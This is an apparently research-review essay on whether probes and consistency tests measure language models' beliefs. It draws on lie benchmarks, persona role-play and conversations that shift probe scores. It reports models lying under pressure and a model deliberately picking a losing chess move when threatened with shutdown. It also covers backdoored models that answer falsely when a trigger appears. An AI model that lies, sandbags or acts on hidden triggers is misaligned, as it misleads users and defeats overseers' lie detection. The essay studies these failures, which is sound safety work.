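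Yang and Jia conclude that the probes measure a "momentary belief", which can conflict with what the model knows. Whether this counts as belief depends on which of the model's answers we use as the criterion. If its belief is the answer it gives about Clinton's birthplace when asked separately, then the belief agrees with the facts on these items and the probe doesn't detect it. If its belief is the answer it has just given, the probe tracks belief rather than truth. By Ren and colleagues' consistency check, the model would have no belief here, because its answers conflict. The links to retraction and further checking support the view that the probe found a state that affects the model's behaviour, but commitment to an answer, rather than belief, would have the same effects.

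### Setting correctness against self-judgement

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. Lu sampled eight answers per question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using questions about mathematics and film actors. When a model gave both correct and incorrect answers to a question, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed each one was correct. Lu kept only pairs for which the model gave at least 70% probability to "yes" or to "no" on both answers.

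The informative cases are correct answers that the model rejected and incorrect answers that it endorsed. A probe that tracks correctness should rank the rejected correct answers above the endorsed incorrect ones, and a probe that tracks the model's judgement should do the reverse. The activations come from the last token of the answer, before the question about the model's belief appears.

Lu first trained each probe on one subject, using only the labels "correct" and "incorrect", and tested it on cases from the other subject where the facts and the model's answers disagreed. Although the probes were trained on factual labels, in all eight tests they tended to rank errors the model endorsed above correct answers it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874.

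A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations for an answer are

x = o·c + j·m,

plus random variation, where o is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and j is +1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. The vectors c and m are the shifts that go with correctness and with self-judgement. If we subtract the average for rejected incorrect answers from the average for endorsed correct ones, we get the direction 2(c + m), which mixes the two. Along this direction, the average score of endorsed errors exceeds that of rejected correct answers by 4(|m|² − |c|²). The probe therefore sides with the model whenever the shift for self-judgement is larger than the shift for correctness.

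Lu then used both sets of labels to estimate one direction for self-judgement and another for correctness. When transferred to the other subject, the self-judgement direction ranked the conflicting cases as expected every time, with AUROCs from 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction ranked them the wrong way round, with AUROCs from 0.167 to 0.441. The difference between the two directions remained after Lu adjusted for the length of an answer and how likely the model was to produce it.

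This is the best available evidence that a probe trained on facts can measure something about the model rather than the facts. It is less clear that what it measures is belief. Lu notes that the judgement may reflect familiarity, fluency, a policy of answering "yes" or commitment to an answer already given. Lu's main experiment also excludes the plainest honest errors. If a model named the wrong actor in all eight attempts, the question would be left out because there would be no correct answer to pair with the wrong one.

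Two further tests, one using MMLU and the other TruthfulQA, don't have this restriction because they supply the candidate answers. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. A model with a firm misconception can endorse the false option and reject the true one, which gives two cases where its judgements conflict with the facts. The self-judgement direction again ranked such cases as expected in all 16 combinations of model, training subject and test, with AUROCs from 0.544 to 0.823. But Lu found that direction using the models' judgements as well as the facts. A more direct test would apply a probe trained on facts alone to misconceptions that a model repeats in different wordings and relies on in other tasks.

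## Does a repeated answer show that the model believes it?

A misconception that a model repeats in different words is a better candidate for a belief than an answer it gives once. But models also repeat statements that researchers have reason to think they don't believe. Ren and colleagues count repetition in favour of belief, while Hopkins and colleagues take it as a further sign that something is wrong when a model repeats a falsehood after being asked "Are you sure?" We can therefore infer little from a repeated answer until we know why it stays the same.

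### Asking the same question three times

Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark has 1,500 examples. Most contain a proposition that the researchers have established as true or false, a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, and neutral questions about the proposition. Before the neutral questions, the model receives the standing instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

The model answers the neutral question three times. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, the researchers add two questions about related details. A second model converts each reply into a value for the proposition and counts vague phrases such as "some people say" as no answer. If the neutral answers conflict, nothing the model states under pressure counts as a lie.

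Requiring three matching answers to a yes-or-no question is a weak test. A model that answered at random would pass 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³), and one that said "yes" 80% of the time would pass 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). Adding two more questions of the same kind would lower the pass rates to 6% and 33%. The related questions also require the model to give compatible answers to different wordings, which repetition does not.

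The rule for inconsistent answers affects the honesty score, which is one minus the share of lies. Llama-3.2-1B had the lowest lie rate of the models tested, at 13.1%, but it was explicitly honest in only 13.9% of examples. In most of the rest, it evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of examples, about twice as often, but was explicitly honest in 47.6%. When Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no consistent belief, the tendency of larger models to be less honest weakened but didn't disappear.

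The models' statements under pressure also varied from run to run. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of examples when it answered each pressure prompt once, and lied at least once in 63.0% of examples when it answered each prompt ten times. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates don't show how often current assistants lie.

### When pressure changes the answer

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one example, a model has to choose which of two chess moves leads to checkmate. When the prompt describes it as a strong chess program, it picks the right move. When the prompt threatens it with shutdown for playing too well, it picks the wrong move and keeps that choice after the user asks it to reconsider.

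The change of answer suggests that the model knew the better move, but some answers change at random. When Hopkins and colleagues tested whether models agree with a user's mistaken opinion, mentioning the opinion sometimes shifted the answer towards it and sometimes away from it. Counting every shift towards the user as a lie therefore produced many doubtful labels. In a related setting, which tested whether models favour messages presented as their own, 46% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies. Researchers could estimate how often answers change at random by asking the neutral question twice and counting the changes.

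The review also changed what the labels mean. GPT-5 was instructed to label a statement a lie if it conflicted with evidence in the transcript or with the task's recorded truth, and to exclude honest mistakes. The final labels therefore depend on known facts and GPT-5's judgement as well as the model's neutral answers. Hopkins and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with a human annotator's on only about ten examples per category. The two agreed on 80% of the factual lies from MASK.

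Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. One explanation they consider is that some prompts changed the model's belief, so the detector learned to recognise a change of context. But the result doesn't show that the labels were wrong, because the models may have had no access to the causes of their own answers, or some of the "lies" may have been reflexes.

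### Is the contradiction a lie?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) objects to labels of this kind, using MASK as an example. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach, and the prompt encourages the agent to hide one. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a scene in which the agent snaps to attention and assures the President that everything is secure. MASK would label this response dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction, where a character's false statement isn't a lie by the author.

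Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether MASK's prompts looked like ones they would receive in real use. All except Gemma judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts written by real developers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to guess the author's job, it often named AI safety researchers or AI engineers for the MASK prompts but seldom for the real ones. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that asking about plausibility may itself make a model more likely to judge a prompt implausible.

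Their other objection is that a model may not keep its neutral belief when the context changes. They told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then had so much trouble convincing it otherwise that they think its belief about its identity had changed. After MASK's prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly.

If the model is playing a role, its statement under pressure in MASK may not be a lie. This doesn't cast doubt on its neutral answers, which it gives in separate conversations without a role. A change of belief is a more serious problem, because a statement can't contradict a belief the model no longer has. Gemini's quick return to its own identity suggests that MASK's prompts don't usually change its beliefs that deeply, and makes role-play a more likely explanation.

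Ren and colleagues tried to prevent both problems by excluding obviously fictional scenarios and prompts with supposed new evidence, and by favouring tasks such as press statements, where a false output could mislead a real audience. The White House example comes from the part of MASK where the prompt supplies the facts and there are no neutral questions, so it isn't evidence against the three-question procedure.

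Two checks also support the labels. Across 150 examples, the automatic lie labels matched labels based on human readings of the same answers 86.4% of the time. This check tests whether the second model interpreted the answers correctly, but not whether the answers expressed beliefs. Ren and colleagues also removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement was true. Its replies matched the labels in 83.6% of the cases that MASK had classified as clearly honest or clearly dishonest.

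Smith and colleagues grant that MASK aims to measure how often a model lies, not to label single cases. They also accept that questioning a model and checking that its answers stay consistent across rephrasings is often enough to find out what it believes in a given context. This method can fail when the model is keeping up a lie, since it may repeat the lie however the question is worded. Mislabelled cases would matter less for comparing models if they were equally common in all of them, but we can't assume this because larger and newer models generally found MASK's prompts less plausible.

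### Asking a model about its own answer

Asad and colleagues ask a model to choose one of ten ratings for its own answer, from "almost certainly incorrect" (scored as 0.05) to "almost certainly correct" (scored as 0.95). The model gives one rating along with the answer and another in a new conversation that contains only the question and the answer.

They also ask in a new conversation whether the answer is correct and read the probabilities of the possible next tokens. If p_T is the total probability of tokens such as "True" and "Yes", and p_F is the total for "False" and "No", then

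P(True) = p_T / (p_T + p_F).

The table gives averages for answers that a separate model, GPT-5-Nano, flagged as deceptive after reading each answer, the reasoning behind it and the correct answer. DeceptionBench is a set of scenarios with conflicting motives and outside pressures.

| Model and questions | Did the prompt request a false answer? | Rating with the answer | Rating in a new conversation | P(True) |
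|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | No | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B, DeceptionBench | No | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | No | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, DeceptionBench | No | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-32B, MASK | Yes | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, MASK | Yes | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

When the prompt didn't request a false answer, the same two models rated their unflagged answers 0.77 to 0.81 on average in a new conversation. The low ratings for flagged answers therefore can't just reflect an instruction to be wrong.

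GLM's ratings and its P(True) support opposite conclusions about the same answers. The format may explain this, since the model writes one to three sentences of reasoning before it gives a rating but has to produce "True" or "False" immediately. A general tendency to answer "True" would also explain the gap. In either case, P(True) can't be read directly as GLM's degree of belief.

Ratings can still help rank answers. When the prompt did not request a falsehood, using low ratings to flag answers gave AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 for Qwen and 0.72 and 0.83 for GLM. These ratings were given with the answer identified. The AUROC reached 0.99 when the test included answers to prompts that requested falsehoods, but Asad and colleagues warn that this figure may partly reflect differences between the prompts.

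A new conversation removes the instruction, but the answer keeps the wording that the instruction produced. If a false answer sounds evasive or includes a strained justification, the model can detect a problem from the wording alone, without using any belief about the claim. Researchers could check this by rewriting the claim in plain words and asking for the rating again.

Some of the lowest ratings may also reflect ethical disapproval instead of disbelief. Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B gave average ratings of 0.050 to 0.054 to false answers requested for ThoughtCrime, a set of ethically charged choices. The reference answer in ThoughtCrime is the ethical option, so a model may rate another option "almost certainly incorrect" because it considers that option unethical.

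### Known facts or the model's own claims?

If researchers choose propositions whose truth they know, they can write related questions in advance and compare the model's answers with the facts. This can reveal stable mistakes, such as a model naming Sydney as Australia's capital in every context. However, a model can pass by recall alone. Well-known facts appear in many forms in training data, so a model may answer a reworded question correctly just by remembering another sentence. Recall is part of what we expect of belief, but a test that requires only recall can't show that the model relies on the fact in other tasks.

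Researchers who start from the model's own claims can test the exact statements they are worried about, including ones that no fact set covers, such as an assistant's report that it has finished a task. But a model's answer about a claim can depend on who appears to have made it. Hopkins and colleagues found that models detected lies better when asked about another AI's conversation than when asked about their own. They suggest that a model in a role may avoid breaking character when asked about itself.

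The two approaches can give opposite results for the same question. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models, based on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen2.5-72B, gave their false answers average ratings of 0.84 and 0.87. Both were right at least 90% of the time on matched prompts without the trigger. A test of known facts without the trigger would therefore usually indicate that the model believes the correct answer, while asking for a rating alongside the triggered answer indicates that it believes the false one.

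Asad and colleagues conclude that the models behave as though they believe the false answers. But the models may simply rate as correct whatever they have just answered. The trigger was still in the prompt when they gave the rating, so asking for the rating again without the trigger would help separate these explanations.

### What else can keep an answer the same?

Consistent answers show that a test is reliable, but not what it measures. Models also repeat refusals they were trained to give. Smith and colleagues point out that models sometimes deny abilities they clearly show in other contexts. If training has produced a stock denial, the model may give it however the question is worded, and a restatement test would count this as a stable belief that the model lacks the ability.

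Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, studied how far consistent answers predict behaviour. They gave 17 models three questionnaires that psychologists use to measure sexism, racism and moral values in people. When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as a sample of 150 people in the United States. Changing "Your answer:" to "Your answer?" also left most answers the same. Reversing the order of the answer options changed far more answers, although it doesn't change the meaning. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism test, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism test. Jung and colleagues judge the overall reliability to be moderate.

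The scores were also related to one another as psychological theory predicts. For instance, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47. The researchers then had 16 of the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. But the questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with the models' behaviour on these tasks. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women used many words about warmth and community, a stereotype that can harm job applicants.

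Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt items such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger safety training that an ordinary request for a letter doesn't. The model would then reject the item however it was worded, but its letters would still show the same bias. The study shows that related tests can agree with each other and still fail to predict behaviour. Its questionnaires all used fixed options, and follow-up questions in a restatement test can also share a format. The study doesn't show that restated facts are equally poor predictors, because it covers attitudes rather than factual beliefs and uses only one kind of task for each attitude.

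Clinical psychologists look for fixed patterns of response before they interpret a questionnaire. They use validity scales, which detect people who, for example, agree with everything or present themselves too favourably. Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, adapted these scales for 20 models and 524 test items. After most answers, the model had to choose whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it was correct. One index measures fixed responding:

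larger of (answers kept, answers withdrawn) / all answers.

A model scores 0.95 whether it keeps 95 of 100 answers or withdraws 95. Another index is the share of wrong answers that the model keeps. Qwen 80B Think kept 97.4% of its wrong answers, so its keeping an answer was little evidence that the answer was right.

Cacioli classified the self-reports of four models as invalid. For the other 16, the correlation between keeping an answer and being correct averaged 0.18 and was statistically significant for 14 of them. For three of the four models with invalid self-reports, the correlation was close to zero. Models that kept wrong answers in one group of tasks tended to do so in the others, with a reliability of 0.92. A systematic bias can therefore pass a consistency check.

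The screening has its own problems. A model that believes its mistakes would also keep its wrong answers, so a high score on that index can't distinguish firm misconceptions from a habit of keeping every answer. The fourth invalid model, DeepSeek-R1, had a correlation of −0.80, so its decisions were strongly informative about correctness, but in reverse. On 37% of its correct answers, it withdrew the answer and also bet that the answer was right, which suggests it may have misunderstood the options. The initial screen also passed an artificial respondent that kept 80% of its answers at random.

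Restatement tests could include reversed questions as a simple version of this check. If a model agrees that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, it should reject the claim that the rate was 5% or lower. Reversed questions would detect a model that says "yes" to everything, but not a stock falsehood that the model adapts to each wording.

### Does a stable belief resist challenge?

A more demanding approach is to predict, before anyone challenges a model's answers, which ones will hold up. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) try to do this with probes in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They describe a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also gives some support to "Oslo is in Sweden". The belief about Oslo should then be easier to disturb than the one about Paris.

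They use Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method to sort statements into true, false and neither. A statement that the probe classifies as true counts as a belief. The researchers then take every other statement x that the probe doesn't classify as false and put it before the belief P, in the form "Given x, P". Another probe estimates the probability of P in that context. The belief's stability is

γ(P) = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x).

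The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that count as beliefs. If P's probability stays above t with 176 of 200 other statements, P's stability is 0.88. Across the 12 models, the typical average stability was also 0.88 for beliefs about cities, compared with 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines.

Dies and colleagues compared stability with behaviour by pairing beliefs that the probe rated about equally probable but that differed in stability. The model judged each statement true or false, and a simulated user then disagreed three times. The researchers measured how far the probability of the original answer moved at each step and averaged the three changes. The probability moved more on average for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

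The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 of the 36 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. If stability had no relation to movement, we would expect about one interval above zero by chance, so the 11 are hard to attribute to chance. But the models judged many of the same statements, so the 36 results aren't independent.

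Movement also may not measure loss of belief. A probability that falls from 0.9 to 0.6, then 0.3, then 0 has an average movement of 0.3. So does one that goes from 0.9 to 0.6, back to 0.9 and down to 0.6 again, although the model still favours its original answer at the end. The comparison also leaves out pairs in which the model's first answer to either statement disagreed with the probe. The probe was trained on factual labels, so these pairs could have helped show whether it was tracking the model's beliefs or the facts.

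The challenges expressed disagreement without offering evidence. A model may therefore change its answer only to comply with the user, or keep it because it resists any correction. Dies and colleagues note that a wrong answer that withstood all counterevidence would be very stable but unreliable. They propose varying how relevant and trustworthy the new information is, to distinguish fragile beliefs from ones that the model revises for good reason.

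## Whose belief is measured when a model plays a role or the context changes?

An instruction to play a character changes the context more than a user's disagreement does. A language model told "You are a staunch flat-earther" will deny that the Earth is a globe, but will affirm it when told "You are a helpful assistant". Both replies are the model's own answers, so an answer key built from them depends on which character the researcher assigns.

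Von Klinski and colleagues measure the assistant's belief. They define its default belief as the stance it keeps across five sampled answers under the plain assistant prompt. They count a statement that contradicts this stance as a lie, even if it suits the character the model is playing, because users who read a false claim face the same risk whether the model was deceiving them or acting a part.

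That makes sense for someone monitoring a deployed assistant, but it doesn't establish that the assistant's beliefs are the model's. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writers, and companies then train it to adopt the assistant character. The default belief is therefore what one heavily trained character says when it has no reason to lie.

### Wizards, phrenologists and conspiracy theorists

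Von Klinski and colleagues wrote prompts for 15 characters who reject basic facts. Five are contemporary, such as an astrologer, five are fictional, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books, and five are historical, such as a phrenologist. The prompts describe the character but don't dictate its answers. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and wrongly in character.

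They then tested probes trained with eight earlier recipes, one of them in two versions. On Llama, most separated true responses from false ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false response followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could have scored well by detecting which prompt was used.

The researchers removed that clue by placing both responses after the same persona prompt. The flat-earther's prompt, for example, precedes both the denial that the Earth is round and the assistant's correct answer. They call this the shared-persona prefill, where "prefill" means that they insert the response instead of letting the model write it. A probe that follows the default belief should still score near 1, while one that follows the character's view should score near 0.

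Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about its own honesty, fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The inserted text can't be the whole explanation, because the same probe scored 0.991 when the researchers put both responses after the assistant prompt instead.

### Three properties that can pass for truth

After a persona prompt, the true response is also less likely and disobeys the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues built three more test sets to test whether such properties had caused the probes to err. In each, the true answer lacks a property that usually goes with truth.

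For likelihood, they showed the model a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, the model gave nearly all its probability to the wrong answer. For persona belief, they told the model it was playing Nora, who privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, and that its reply could agree or disagree with her. For compliance, they asked for a sum in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but obeys the instruction.

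The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A high score always means the probe ranked true answers above false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Each response after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
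| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' own training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The fact-trained chat probe ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one about nine times in ten. In its training set, the user's message asks the model to state a fact, so every false statement also breaks an instruction. That overlap could explain the result, but a version trained on bare statements, with no instruction, did even worse (0.070). Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that models come to represent falsehood and disobedience in similar ways because companies train assistants to be honest.

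Compliance may also explain why Ying and colleagues' fact-trained probes did little better than chance on two datasets about lying. The false answers in those datasets deferred to a user or followed an instruction, so a probe that responds to both truth and compliance would receive conflicting signals.

In the likelihood test, each question comes with a line that gives the correct answer, so a probe can pass just by checking whether the reply matches that line. Results also vary between models. On the persona-belief test, the fact-trained chat recipe scored 0.791 on Llama, 0.000 on Gemma 3 and 1.000 on Gemma 4, so researchers can't assume that a recipe validated on one model measures the same thing in another.

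### A probe trained to resist compliance

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on true and false statements, their negations, and items in which obeying an instruction requires a false answer. For example, the system prompt might read "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both "Yes" and "No" as replies and labels "Yes" as honest because it is correct. Adding these items to the fact-trained chat recipe raised the compliance score on Llama from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.976.

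The researchers acknowledge that the perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those confounders. The shared-persona score is more impressive, since the training set contains no flat-earthers or wizards. But truth also conflicts with compliance and likelihood in that test, so it partly measures the same skill as the confounder tests.

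Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 when both responses followed the persona prompt. The new probe did worst on fictional characters, and on Gemma 3 its shared-persona score for the Harry Potter wizard was 0.693. This may be because the training text describes the characters' worlds at length, which could entangle their facts with real ones. Because the answer key is filtered, the high scores could reflect either the assistant's belief or the fact itself.

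### What changes inside a model that plays Darwin?

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports experiments in which models, mainly Llama 3.3 70B, play historical characters. The researchers compare false statements that Charles Darwin or his contemporaries would probably have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements on similar topics that they would have rejected. A probe that tracks modern fact should score both kinds low, while a probe that tracks the character's beliefs should score the accepted falsehoods higher.

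The researchers trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's factual statements and rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also made the model assert a false claim, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked the model a question whose answer depends on the claim.

The table compares three ways of training Llama. The second, character training, starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview and also trains the model on self-descriptions in character. The third produces emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful data, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly more generally.

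| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows use different claims. Those for the historical characters are falsehoods of the period. For the misaligned model, the probe score covers denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the other two columns cover a wider range of falsehoods.

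How convincingly a model plays a character does not reliably predict its probe scores. After training on 300 answers, the model identified itself as the character in 98% of replies, yet the scores for the character's false beliefs hardly rose. The misaligned Llama gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, but its probe scores shifted much more. The researchers conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says but leaves its representation of truth mostly intact.

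When challenged, the models trained on 300 answers defended 65% of the true claims that their characters would have accepted, but only 14% of the false ones. Playing a modest character can't account for the low rate on false claims, since the models defended most of the true ones, even though the prompt for Darwin describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. The misaligned models are harder to interpret because they defended falsehoods at high rates in every category, including ordinary facts, probably partly from a general tendency not to back down.

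These researchers supply the statements and put them in the user's message, whereas von Klinski and colleagues score responses that the models wrote. A model may process a user's claim about the aether without adopting it, so a low score there doesn't establish what happens when the model makes the claim itself. Supplying the statements does make compliance a less likely explanation for the score, because the model hasn't chosen an answer to please anyone. The researchers report similar results with the statements in the assistant's message, but the model didn't write those statements either.

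### Has the belief changed, or the instrument?

A bathroom scale may read two kilograms lower on carpet than on tiles, even though the person's weight is the same. The scale lacks what psychologists call measurement invariance. A measure is invariant across conditions if people, or here propositions, with the same level of the attribute have the same distribution of scores in every condition. Without invariance, a difference in scores between two conditions may come from the instrument rather than the attribute.

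For a probe, a simple version is

score = a_c + k_c·B + error,

where B is how firmly the model believes the proposition and c is the context, such as a persona prompt. Invariance requires a_c and k_c to be the same in every context. If a_c falls, all scores fall by the same amount. If k_c shrinks, the scores of believed and disbelieved propositions move closer together. A change of belief should instead affect the propositions that the context bears on and leave the rest alone.

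The table from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives the average change in the probe's raw score, before conversion to a probability, when a prompt tells Llama to play a historical character.

| Statements | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Simple facts accepted in every era | −2.38 |
| Obvious falsehoods | −1.99 |
| Falsehoods the character would reject | −1.88 |
| Modern facts | −1.73 |
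| Truths the character would accept | −1.61 |
| Falsehoods the character would accept | −0.91 |

A fall of 2.38 would turn a probability of 0.88 into 0.41. Playing Darwin gives a model no reason to doubt simple facts that Darwin also accepted, let alone to doubt them more than it doubts his mistakes. A fall in a_c explains most of this pattern better than a change in belief does. These scores also come from layer 30, and the researchers found that their probe's performance on statements in chat format fell to chance between layers 24 and 30. They therefore use layer 56 for most of their main results and report differences between kinds of statement instead of raw scores.

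Subtracting the scores for one kind of statement from the scores for another cancels a shift that affects both equally, but not one that depends on some other feature of the sentences, such as how old-fashioned they sound. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model 32 biographical facts about a character without naming the person, and the scores for accepted falsehoods rose by 0.88 relative to those for rejected ones. Facts about other characters produced a relative rise of 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts unrelated to any character produced one of 0.33. Much of the effect therefore doesn't require facts about the right character.

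Where a probe reads the activations can matter as much as the context. Von Klinski and colleagues kept the model and the probe's training facts the same but moved the reading from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the message, and the AUROC on the personas rose from 0.628 to 0.900.

Retraining the probe for each condition can correct for a change in the model's truth direction, but only if the training labels still describe the model's beliefs. Character training turned Llama's truth direction far from the original, with an average cosine of 0.40 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). After character training, a retrained probe gave lower scores to modern truths that the character's era rejected, but the original probe did not. The trained model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, which supports the retrained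 probe's result.

### Context that should make no difference

Irrelevant text provides a cleaner test of invariance, because it gives a model no reason to change its mind. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, applied probes to a hypothesis with and without other sentences in front of it. In one example, the hypothesis answers a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and a relevant premise states that December falls in New York's winter. The researchers also replaced the premises with unrelated sentences or random characters. They measured the error as

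|p(h after irrelevant text) − p(h alone)| / |p(h after relevant premises) − p(h alone)|,

where p(h) is the probe's probability for the hypothesis. If relevant premises raise it from 0.50 to 0.70 and random characters raise it to 0.66, the error is 0.8.

Probes trained on science questions without premises had average errors on Llama-2-7B of 0.68 to 1.04 with random characters and 0.79 to 1.22 with unrelated sentences. Irrelevant text changed the scores about as much as relevant text did. Training the probes with relevant premises reduced the errors to between 0.43 and 0.67.

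The model's own outputs have the same problem as the probes. Schouten and colleagues ran the same test on the probabilities that the model gave to "correct" and "incorrect", and the errors were 0.96 and 0.90. An answer key built from those outputs would have the same weakness. The models are old and small by current standards, and the errors may well be lower in newer ones, but researchers can easily run this control on any model.

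Relevant premises raised the probabilities of hypotheses they supported and lowered those of hypotheses they contradicted, even for probes trained without premises. In Llama-2-13B, shifting the activations of a supporting premise towards "false" lowered the probability of the hypothesis by up to about ten percentage points. So these directions carry information that the model uses in its inferences, even though irrelevant text also disturbs them.

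If a prompt includes a statement that a premise is incorrect, the model may accept that statement or rely on its own view of the premise. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version responded more to assertions in the prompt than the version without that tuning did. A probe score in context can therefore reflect a claim that the model has accepted for the sake of the conversation.

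### Conversations that reverse the scores

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tracked probe scores over longer conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They added yes-or-no questions at different points, inserted each possible answer, and subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. The sum of these differences over all questions is positive when the right answers score higher overall and negative when the wrong ones do.

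They started with a conversation in which the user declares it "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. After a few exchanges, the sum for basic science questions turned negative. The probe had apparently learned which answer was expected in the situation. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day examples, with factual labels for both, much as von Klinski and colleagues trained theirs on forced wrong answers.

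The new probe's scores still reversed in longer conversations, but only for questions about the topic of the conversation. The researchers replayed one conversation in which a model comes to claim consciousness and another in which it describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, scores for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same.

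The general questions work like anchor items in psychology, which researchers expect to stay constant across conditions and use to check the instrument. They held steady, so a uniform change in a_c or k_c can't explain the reversal. The model may have changed its beliefs about the topic, or the probe may measure the view of whichever character is speaking.

Two further results favour the second explanation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. When the model had told a story about a civilisation inside the sun, without playing a character in it, the scores barely changed. Lampinen and colleagues therefore interpret their findings more as role-play than as changes in knowledge or belief. However, they tested few conversations, and whether a model has conscious experiences is too unsettled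 to serve well as a known fact. The chakra conversation is better evidence because its questions have clearer answers.

These reversals matter for von Klinski and colleagues' probe because they tested it only on single questions and answers. Training against disobedience did not keep the Gemma probe stable over a conversation. Larger models may be more prone to the problem, since the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 changed the most, the 12-billion version somewhat less, and the 4-billion version little.

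### Long contexts and stated beliefs

Models also change their stated positions without being told to play a character. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas, safety and politics, gave them a task, and asked again. After a debate with another model, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. When the other model used a set persuasion technique, GPT-5 changed up to 72.7%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions after reading long political texts and 10.8% after doing web research on similar topics.

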